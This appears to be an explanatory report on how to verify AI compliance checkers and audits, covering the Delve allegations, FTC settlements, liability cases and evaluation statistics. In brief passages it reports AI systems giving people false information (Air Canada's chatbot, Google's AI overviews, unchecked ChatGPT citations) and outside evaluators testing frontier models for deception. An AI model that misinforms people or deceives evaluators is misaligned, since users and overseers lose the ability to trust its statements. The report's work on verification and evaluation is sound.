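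The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the SOC 2 rules, acted after the allegations but did not name Delve. In April, the AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) covered the threats to auditors' independence from business arrangements with tool providers, and Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* discussed auditors who examine a provider's customers while under contract to that provider.

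The more practical change is in peer review, where accounting firms inspect each other's work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a templated report can look good on its own. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly quick audits, may now pull about five files from different partners and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because nobody tailored the work to the client, the audits do not meet the standards. Since 1 June, AICPA staff have planned to contact review teams before they inspect firms that do this work. Comparing files is a sensible response and takes little effort, since a group of customers made much the same comparison with a text search.

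### What customers faced

Customers who had bought reports in good faith had to work out what they could still claim about their security. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, advised them to treat a control as unproven if the report's conclusion did not match their actual practice, to get written confirmation that the auditor had designed and run its own tests, and to narrow their public security claims until those had been checked. IANS's experts warned that if the reports proved invalid, clients handling American health records could face criminal liability, and those handling Europeans' personal data could face fines of up to 4% of global revenue. Those penalties are for breaking privacy laws, so a company with a worthless report but good security is in much less trouble than one that believed the report and did nothing.

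Some Delve customers said their security did not depend on the vendor. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), published two days after the allegations, stated that the company's security controls "exist and operate independently of Delve". That may well be true, but Scape's customers had wanted an audit so that they wouldn't have to take Scape's word for it.

The author's company fared worse. Although it had passed, larger buyers asked to see the penetration test and the risk assessment, and it had nothing honest to show them. It lost several deals while it redid the work by hand. Many other buyers asked for the SOC 2 report but never opened it, and only those who asked for the documents behind it learned anything from the request. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* reported that technology firms were distancing themselves from Delve soon after the post.

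The known litigation is indirect. In spring 2026, contractors sued Mercor, an AI training company, over a data breach that Mercor linked to compromised software called LiteLLM. *Mercor hit with 5 contractor lawsuits in a week over data breach* (Newsham and Rollet, 2026) reported that one of at least five suits also sought to hold Delve liable. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes another suit that names only Mercor. To succeed against Delve, the contractors would probably have to show that somebody relied on its work and that a proper audit would have prevented the breach. The second won't be easy to prove, since honest audits can also miss a compromised software component.

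### accessiBe and DoNotPay

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has taken two cases further than anyone has taken Delve's.

accessiBe sold a plug-in called accessWidget and advertised that its AI could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual benchmark in American disability lawsuits. In January 2025 the FTC alleged that the plug-in failed on basic parts of websites, including menus, headings, tables and images. It also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid-for reviews as independent opinions. The company agreed to pay $1 million, and the final order of April 2025 bars it from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant unless it has evidence.

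Customers stayed responsible for their own sites. In 2021 a blind shopper sued the eyewear retailer Eyebobs over its website, which used accessiBe's product, and Eyebobs settled.

DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". One of its services was, in effect, a compliance checker that offered to find hundreds of kinds of legal violation on a small business's website using only the owner's email address. DoNotPay claimed this could save $125,000 in legal fees. The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the service did not work, that DoNotPay had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer, and that it had no lawyers checking the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop claiming without evidence that its service performs like a professional.

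Both cases were settled without an admission, so no court tested the FTC's allegations about the products. The orders are still binding, and each later violation can cost more than $50,000. The FTC needed to show only that the company lacked evidence for its claim, not how often the product was wrong. A regulator could ask a vendor that advertises zero errors for the same kind of evidence.

The settlements are small, though, and vendors paid them years after the advertising. A vendor that expects a similar settlement might reasonably treat it as a marketing cost.

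### Who answers for a wrong assessment

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must sign a declaration of conformity, and by signing, it takes responsibility for meeting the requirements. The CV company can't pass that duty to the maker of its compliance checker, but it can try to recover its losses from the maker, up to the cap in the contract.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

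A German ruling went a step further by holding the company that made the AI liable. In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich found Google directly liable for false statements in its AI overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. According to Xapien, which sells AI-written due-diligence reports and so has an interest in the subject, a summary had said that a company was known for dubious business practices, though none of the linked pages supported this. The court treated the summary as Google's own new content, unlike a list of search results, and rejected the argument that Google tells users to check the answers themselves.

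A compliance report written by a language model also looks a lot like new content, and almost every vendor tells users to check it. But the harmed party in the Munich case was the company that Google's summary described, and it had never agreed to any terms. A customer who buys a compliance checker has usually agreed to the vendor's terms, and businesses generally get less protection from terms they signed than consumers do. The ruling may be more useful to outsiders, such as a supplier wrongly accused of breaking the law in an AI-written report. It came from a court of first instance, so higher courts could still disagree.

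The hardest case is the employer that bought the CV tool because the checker wrongly passed it. The employer has no contract with the checker's vendor. It can sue the CV company if their contract promised compliance, but that company may have only five employees and little money. If an accountant signed a report, American courts sometimes let third parties sue for careless misstatements, usually only where the accountant knew that a limited group would rely on the work. If no professional signed anything, as with a self-assessment, the employer doesn't have that option.

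### The case for continuous monitoring

Vendors have a better argument than their marketing suggests. A yearly audit covers only the past, and the company can change its practices the day after the auditor leaves, whereas software can connect to the company's systems and check every day whether, say, logging is on or former employees still have access. Chio, whose own company sells software for managing vendor risk, argues that the industry has based trust on documents and snapshots, and that the gap between suppliers' documents and their actual practice will outlast the Delve affair.

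Suppose logging on the CV tool fails for 30 days in a year. An auditor who checks one random day has about an 8% chance of noticing. One who checks 25 random days, as a careful auditor might, has about an 88% chance, but may find the gap a year late. If the failure lasts three days, checking 25 days gives only about a 19% chance. A daily automatic check finds either failure within a day, when somebody can still fix it.

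There is little evidence that continuous monitoring works in practice. The *Governance-as-Code* pipeline caught undocumented changes early, but only in one chatbot. No study seems to have tested whether companies under continuous monitoring have fewer breaches than similar companies audited yearly.

Monitoring also covers only what software can read in the systems a company connects. Delve advertised continuous monitoring and has cited more than 600 automated tests, but DeepDelver found that most of Delve's integrations were forms for uploading screenshots by hand. A daily check can confirm that the CV company's logs exist, but it can't tell whether the company's bias tests were good enough for Article 10. If it only checks that a file is present, it will report a template copied from the vendor as evidence.

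## What verification would make an assessment trustworthy

A monitoring tool that accepts a copied template has the same weakness as a questionnaire that accepts any answer, because nobody compares the claim with what it describes. A customer, board or regulator relying on an assessment needs to know which of its statements someone has checked, and how. A verifier cannot check a label such as "85% ready" until someone breaks it into separate claims.

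### Splitting the verdict into claims

Suppose it is March 2028 and the AI Act has not changed since the Omnibus. The CV company sends a customer the result of a compliance checker. According to the result, the product is high-risk but exempt from Articles 9 to 15, because the company sold its first copy in November 2027, just before the duties began to apply.

This verdict depends on claims of fact, which describe the product or the company; claims of rule, which describe the law; and claims of application, which connect the two. The conclusion follows only if all of these claims hold.

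| Claim | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells the software under its own name | Fact | A customer contract and the product's login page |
| The software scores and ranks job applicants | Fact | Running it on a batch of CVs |
| The company sold the first copy on 18 November 2027 | Fact | The signed contract, the invoice and the bank record |
| The design has not changed since then | Fact | The release history in the code repository |
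| Annex III, point 4(a), covers software for selecting applicants | Rule | The official text |
| A system on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design later changes significantly | Rule | Article 111(2) as the Omnibus amended it |
| No later change was significant | Application | A specialist's reasoned opinion |
| Articles 9 to 15 do not apply | Conclusion | Logic, once the other seven claims hold |

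In this example, the release history shows that the company replaced the model that scores CVs in January 2028, so the fourth claim is false. The seventh claim now needs a supporting argument, which nobody has made. Ten minutes of reading the release notes was enough to show that the customer may have a false pass.

A verifier who checked only the sentences in the result would not have noticed that later design changes were left out, because the checker had no question about them. To apply Article 111(2), a verifier needs to know the relevant date, whether the design has changed, and whether the system is meant for public authorities, because those systems have a separate deadline. The result supplies only the date. It is safer to start from the rule, list the facts needed to apply it, and then look for them in the result. This is the most direct way to find omissions, which reviewers otherwise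 tend to miss.

### Checking each rule against the text in force

Even an official web page can be out of date, as the Commission's page on Article 43 was after the Omnibus. The authentic text of EU law is in the Official Journal. For the CV company, that means the 2024 regulation and the 2026 regulation that amended it. The EU also publishes a consolidated version that merges the two. It is much easier to read but has no legal force, so a careful verifier uses it to find a passage and the Official Journal to confirm the wording.

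The verifier then compares the claim with the passage one condition at a time and records the date of the text. Words such as "unless" and "only if" deserve the most attention, since a model that paraphrases a rule can drop them without making the sentence look odd. If an assessment of the CV tool depends on ten rules, checking them at 20 minutes each takes a little over three hours. The customer can do this check without the company's help, but it won't reveal that the company supplied a wrong fact.

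Vendors could make this much easier. Tao and colleagues recommend that vendors maintain a versioned legal knowledge base, with explicit rules linked to their sources, rather than rely entirely on a language model's output. Each rule in such a system would have a start and end date. When the Omnibus rewrote Article 111(2), the vendor would have closed the old entry, opened a new one and found every earlier assessment that used the old wording. It could then have warned the customers who received those assessments.

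### Tying each fact to evidence

Auditors generally treat what people tell them as the weakest kind of evidence, and documents they read or processes they watch as stronger. Re-performance, which means repeating the procedure independently, is usually the strongest.

The logging requirement in Article 12 is a simple case. The founder can say that the product keeps logs, and a policy document can describe them, but a template would contain the same description. The verifier submits a test CV at a known time and looks for the entry. A policy document can't make up for a missing entry.

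Bias tests take more care to verify. Suppose the company's file reports that the tool selected 40% of 200 men and 36% of 200 women, an impact ratio of 0.90. If the verifier reruns the calculation on the same records, the answer should match exactly, and a mismatch means that somebody invented or mistyped a number. Detecting whether the company chose its best quarter requires fresh records, and the result will then vary by chance. If the true ratio is 0.90, samples of 200 men and 200 women will usually give ratios between about 0.70 and 1.16, so a second result of 0.78 would not show that the first was wrong. With 2,000 of each, the range narrows to between 0.83 and 0.97.

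The verifier should also pull the records directly, or watch somebody do it, because a company that prepares its own export can leave things out. Comparing the export with an unrelated source can reveal gaps. For example, if the company charges customers for each applicant, and its invoices for the year cover 48,000 applicants while the export contains 36,000, about a quarter of the data is missing.

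Checking ten facts this way might take two days. It is the check most likely to catch the kind of ready-made evidence that Delve's critics described.

### A record that somebody else can replay

Tao and colleagues end their study of compliance checkers with three design principles. A checker should validate what users enter, turn duties into concrete tasks, and keep a record that lets others reproduce and audit the result.

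Validation would have helped the CV company. A checker given the dates of the first sale (November 2027) and the current version (January 2028) could have asked what had changed. Concrete tasks help both the company and a later verifier. A verifier can't check "ensure appropriate data governance" but can check "the head of engineering will rerun the bias test on all 2027 applicants by 30 April", because it names a person, an action and a date.

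The third principle requires the checker to save the input facts, the assumptions, the decision path and the output in a form that users can export. Tao and colleagues found that some checkers displayed their results only temporarily. A useful record for the CV company might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The founder's answers, with the date and the document behind each |
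| Law | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 as amended, in the version in force on 10 March 2028 |
| Tool | The checker's version, the exact language model and its settings, the instructions, and the passages that retrieval supplied |
| Path | Each intermediate finding and the rule it relied on |
| Attempts | Third of three runs, with the results of the first two |
| Open questions | Whether the new scoring model is a significant design change |

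If the checker follows fixed rules, anyone with this record can reproduce the result exactly. A language model may give a different answer next time, and its maker may withdraw it, so the saved output and passages matter more. With them, a verifier can still check whether the passages supported the answer the model gave.

A list of every attempt makes it harder for a company to rerun a compliance checker until it gets a pass, provided that the vendor numbers the runs and the company can't delete any. The list won't include runs made through a second account or a rival product.

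When a question is still open, Tao and colleagues suggest that a report should state its current conclusion, the unresolved fact, and how the conclusion depends on that fact. The CV company's result could have read "exempt, unless the design has changed significantly since 2 December 2027, in which case Articles 9 to 15 apply". A customer with no legal training would then have known what to ask.

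### Sampling the tool's output

These checks all apply to a single assessment. To judge the tool, somebody has to check many of its findings, and a fairly small random sample provides a lot of information.

If a tool got 5% of its findings wrong, the chance that 59 randomly drawn findings would all be correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A tester who finds no errors in 59 can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 findings without an error. If one of the 59 is wrong, the upper limit rises to about 8%, and the tester would need 93 findings with only one error to show that the rate is below 5%.

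The arithmetic works only if the findings are independent and chosen at random. A vendor that picks its own examples can choose 59 correct ones. Findings from the same assessment tend to be right or wrong together, so 59 findings from six reports are much weaker evidence than 59 from 59 reports. To estimate how often the tool wrongly clears a company, the tester should sample only findings of compliance.

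Even a 5% error rate per finding would leave at least one error in about 40% of ten-finding assessments.

Testers can sometimes find more problems per hour by concentrating on cases where they expect trouble, but they then have to reweight the results before quoting an overall error rate. Virgolin and colleagues used this approach to check the language model that marked the answers in the AI Act challenge. They drew 26 of their 50 cases from failing marks or marks that had varied when the model marked the same answer three times, and 24 from ordinary cases.

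The agreement rate can also depend on which of the model's verdicts are sampled. The human reviewer agreed with the model in all 50 cases, but in two of them the model had marked the answer as a pass twice and a fail once. The sample happened to include a pass in both. Had it included the fails, agreement would have been 48 out of 50.

### Planting breaches

Random sampling is a slow way to find false passes because a specialist must discover each breach the tool missed. It is quicker to plant breaches, called seeded violations, in test files and count how many the tool finds.

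Testers can copy the method of AIReg-Bench, a dataset for which Marino and colleagues had a language model write breaches of particular articles into fictional documentation. Fifteen of its 120 excerpts concern hiring, and the code that generates the excerpts is public. But a breach planted this way isn't always clear. The instructions steered two-thirds of the excerpts towards non-compliance, yet only 39% of the experts' 360 scores were a 1 or a 2. Some planted breaches were apparently too mild or too arguable for the experts to recognise. Testers should have specialists agree on each breach before using it, or the tool will be marked down for missing breaches that don't exist.

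If a checker finds 18 of 20 seeded violations, its measured detection rate is 90%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 99%. In the earlier example, where 40% of companies were in breach and the tool passed 90% of the compliant ones, a detection rate in that range would mean that between 1% and 19% of passes were wrong. Finding 180 of 200 gives the same 90% rate with a narrower interval of 85% to 94%.

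The test also needs files with no breaches, because a tool that flagged everything would find all 20. The total can hide a pattern in the misses. If four of the 20 files described a company that had never tested for bias, and both misses were among those four, the tool would have missed half the cases of a breach that is perhaps the most likely in a real company.

If an agent gathers its own evidence, testers can plant a fault in a copy of the company's systems and check whether the agent's report mentions it. For example, they might switch off logging for one type of request or replace the latest bias test with one from two years ago. The testers should keep the test files secret and replace them regularly so that vendors can't tune their products to them.

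### Why a second model is a weak check

Running a second model over the first one's work costs very little, and vendors may present it as verification. Its value depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. If each model misses a share *m* of breaches, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

m² + r × m(1 − m)

In the earlier example, where each model missed 20% of breaches, the share missed by both was 4% if their misses were unrelated (r = 0) and 20% if they were identical (r = 1). If r is 0.5, the share is 12%.

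The available evidence suggests that the correlation between models' errors, r, is substantial. The models that Kim, Garg and colleagues compared in 2025 shared wrong answers far more often than chance would produce. But they were answering multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't directly give a value of r for compliance work. A vendor can measure r by planting known violations and recording which ones each model misses. If two models each miss 20 of 100, they should both miss about four of the same violations by chance. If they both miss 12, r is 0.5.

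Different models can also make the same mistake because they are given the same information. If the founder's description leaves out the January redesign, every model that works from it will miss the redesign.

When models agree with each other but not with an answer key, it isn't always clear whether the models or the key is wrong. One question in the AI Act challenge asked about duties for AI systems that interact directly with people. All 16 answers, from eight systems in two rounds, omitted at least one expected reference, which would hardly ever happen if their errors were unrelated. But the key expected both Article 50(1), which covers these systems, and Article 50(4), which is mainly about deepfakes. The key may well be wrong, and reading Article 50 is the way to find out.

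A second model is still worth running because it can catch random errors. It is a better check if it works from different evidence, for example by reading the code repository while the first reads the documents. An ordinary program that counts log entries is better still, because it does not share the models' error patterns.

### Independence and access

A good method doesn't help if the verifier has a reason to find no problems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how customers can be misled without any false statement, when an assessor agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report that customers mistake for a wider endorsement. If the same firm helped design the controls, its objectivity is also in doubt. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, publish their methods and criteria, and submit to independent quality review. She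 runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules would probably bring her business. They would also have ruled out much of what Delve's customers say they received.

An independent verifier is more likely to report a problem, but they also need enough access to find it. A verifier who sees only the CV company's documents can't discover the January redesign unless the company wrote it down. With read-only access to the code repository, they would see the change, and the engineer who made it could explain it in an hour.

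Disclosing the use of AI takes almost no effort and helps a verifier decide what to check first, though it doesn't verify anything itself. If Deloitte had told the Australian department that ChatGPT had completed its citations, the department could have started by checking whether the cited works existed.

### Accreditation and notified bodies

A customer can rarely judge an assessor's competence, so a national accreditation body checks the firms that issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what that body should require of firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including competent and impartial auditors. A customer can check a public register in a few minutes to see whether the firm that issued a certificate is accredited.

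The accreditation body examines the certifier, and the certifier examines how the company manages its AI work, but nobody in this chain tests whether the CV ranking is biased.

Under the EU AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the provider it assesses, may not offer consultancy that conflicts with its role, and must carry liability insurance unless its government assumes the liability. When it examines technical documentation, it can get access to the training and test data, demand more evidence, and run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. The Act also makes it harder for a provider to try one body after another until it gets approval. A provider that applies for approval of its quality management system must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about approvals they refuse.

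The provider still chooses and pays the body, but these rules deal with several of the failures in New York's bias audits. They do not help the CV company's customers, because the Act lets providers of employment systems assess themselves.

Some newer schemes add repeated technical tests. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC that pairs a SOC 2 examination with an AI agent certification that includes new tests every quarter. Under a similar scheme for CV tools, someone would have tested the replacement model within about three months.

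### Inspection and liability

Regulators have the strongest access. Those enforcing the AI Act can demand a provider's documentation and data sets and, if other checks have failed, its source code. How much this deters a careless company depends on how often regulators use these powers. In the earlier example, the CV company could be fined up to €60,000. If a proper review costs €7,500, a company that thinks only about money will skip it unless it expects at least a 12.5% chance of being inspected and fined the maximum. Random inspections would give every company some reason to prepare, while inspections prompted by complaints mostly reach products whose faults applicants can see.

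Liability can also give an assessor a reason to check more carefully. An insured notified body can lose money if it carelessly passes a product, whereas most checker vendors are liable for little more than a year's fees. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and an applicant whom the product wrongly marked down may never learn that the product was assessed.

### The American commitments of late 2026

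The most prominent recent promise of outside checking came on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Under the accord, companies should have internal controls on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

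The accord had no dates. The companies agreed some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| An outside auditor under contract | End of December 2026 |
| An in-house team that watches over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
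| Baseline company standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent board members (a target, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

The auditors may start work a month before the companies have standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. Their task is also unclear. The accord calls for an assessment of whether controls work, which is a test at a point in time. The December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has the companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like a continuing job.

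The commitments are voluntary. President Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no way to enforce them. Desai mainly objects that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

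Even a rigorous audit under the accord would cover only a developer's own safety controls. If the CV company built its product on one of these developers' models, a good audit report would give its customers no information about the product's compliance with Article 10, and a supplier that put the report in a procurement file would risk giving buyers false assurance.

### What outside evaluators can see

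Anthropic and OpenAI had been working with outside evaluators well before the accord. OpenAI has given independent testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and lets them use their own methods. For GPT-5, outside teams tested abilities such as long autonomous work, deception and offensive hacking. This is a form of re-performance, since the evaluators don't have to rely on the company's test results.

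In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic went beyond model access when it asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, to review a report on risks from Anthropic's models. According to METR, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents (some unredacted), written answers, and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on evidence the public could not see, so readers can tell which conclusions they can't check.

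METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended the approach to several companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, then published a public one after the companies approved which non-public information it could include. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically instead of tying it to product launches, so a company can't limit scrutiny to the models it chooses to release.

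The approval step is the weak point. Companies have real secrets to protect, but a reader can't tell whether they left out a detail for that reason or to avoid embarrassment. It would help if the published report stated how many passages the company had withheld and whether any of them would have changed a conclusion.

These evaluators tested what models can do and how companies control them, not legal compliance. Still, the CV company's customers would benefit from similar access on a smaller scale: the running product, the records behind the bias test, and a conversation with an engineer.

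### What the checks cost

The table gives rough costs for the CV tool at about €300 an hour, based on BSI's listed audit fee of €2,390 a day. The hours are estimates, and a messy company would take longer.

| Check | Rough cost | False pass it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against dated official text | 3 hours, €1,000 per assessment | One that uses an outdated deadline or drops a condition | Wrong facts |
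| Facts against evidence, with re-performance | 2 days, €4,800 per assessment | One that relies on a template or an unusually good quarter | A misread rule |
| A specialist's own conclusion, written before seeing the tool's | 1 day, €2,400 per assessment | One that ignores the redesign | Whatever the company conceals |
| Second model | A few euros per assessment | One caused by a random slip | Errors the models share |
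| Log of attempts | Almost nothing per assessment | One that took several tries | Tries with another product |
| Random sample of 59 findings | 30 hours, €9,000 per tool version | Those from a tool that is often wrong | Rare errors |
| 20 seeded violations and 20 clean files | 120 hours, €36,000 per tool version | Those from a tool that can't see a type of breach | Types nobody planted |

The two tests of the tool are the most expensive, but a vendor with 1,000 customers could pay for both by charging each one €45. A small firm could not afford them alone, so the vendor or a public body would have to commission them and publish the results. The tests would have to be repeated, at least in part, after an update to the underlying model.

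The three human checks of a single assessment cost about €8,200, more than the €7,500 review that automated tools were supposed to replace. If every assessment needed all three, the access argument would largely fail. A sensible way to save money is to check only the claims that could reverse the verdict. For the CV company, those are the date of first sale, the later changes and whether the product ranks people. A verifier with the right access could probably settle the facts in half a day, for about €1,200. The checker can reduce the cost further by presenting each claim next to its source and evidence.

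Checking only the most important claims leaves the others unverified, and the judgment about which claims matter can be wrong. Customers should be told which claims nobody checked.

### Questions that no check can settle

The verifier now has release notes proving that the CV company replaced its scoring model in January 2028. Whether this was a "significant" design change is a legal question that more evidence may not settle.

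A recital in the AI Act's non-binding introduction equates a significant change in substance with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. But a company that sold its product before the deadline had no duty to do a conformity assessment, so there may be no initial assessment to compare the change with. Lawyers could argue that any unplanned replacement of the scoring model counts, or that a new model with the same purpose and similar accuracy does not, and no court has settled the question.

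The same difficulty arises wherever the Act uses a term of degree. Re-performance can establish that the tool wrongly rejects 6% of qualified applicants, but not whether the tool has the "appropriate" level of accuracy that Article 15 requires. Until the harmonised standards are finished, the verifier has no official number to compare that rate with.

Statistical tests don't help either, since nobody can mark an answer right or wrong when the law is unsettled. If nine of the 59 sampled findings turn on unsettled questions, only 50 can count towards the error rate, and its upper limit rises from about 5% to 5.8%. The tester should report the nine separately. One way to identify them is to have three specialists answer independently and treat disagreement as a sign that the question is unsettled, though specialists who agree can still turn out to be wrong.

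Guidelines from the Commission would narrow the disagreement, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, and a case may take years to reach the Court. In the meantime, the customer can use the purchase contract to require the CV company to meet Articles 9 to 15 whether or not the exemption applies, and to hand over the bias test and the records behind it.
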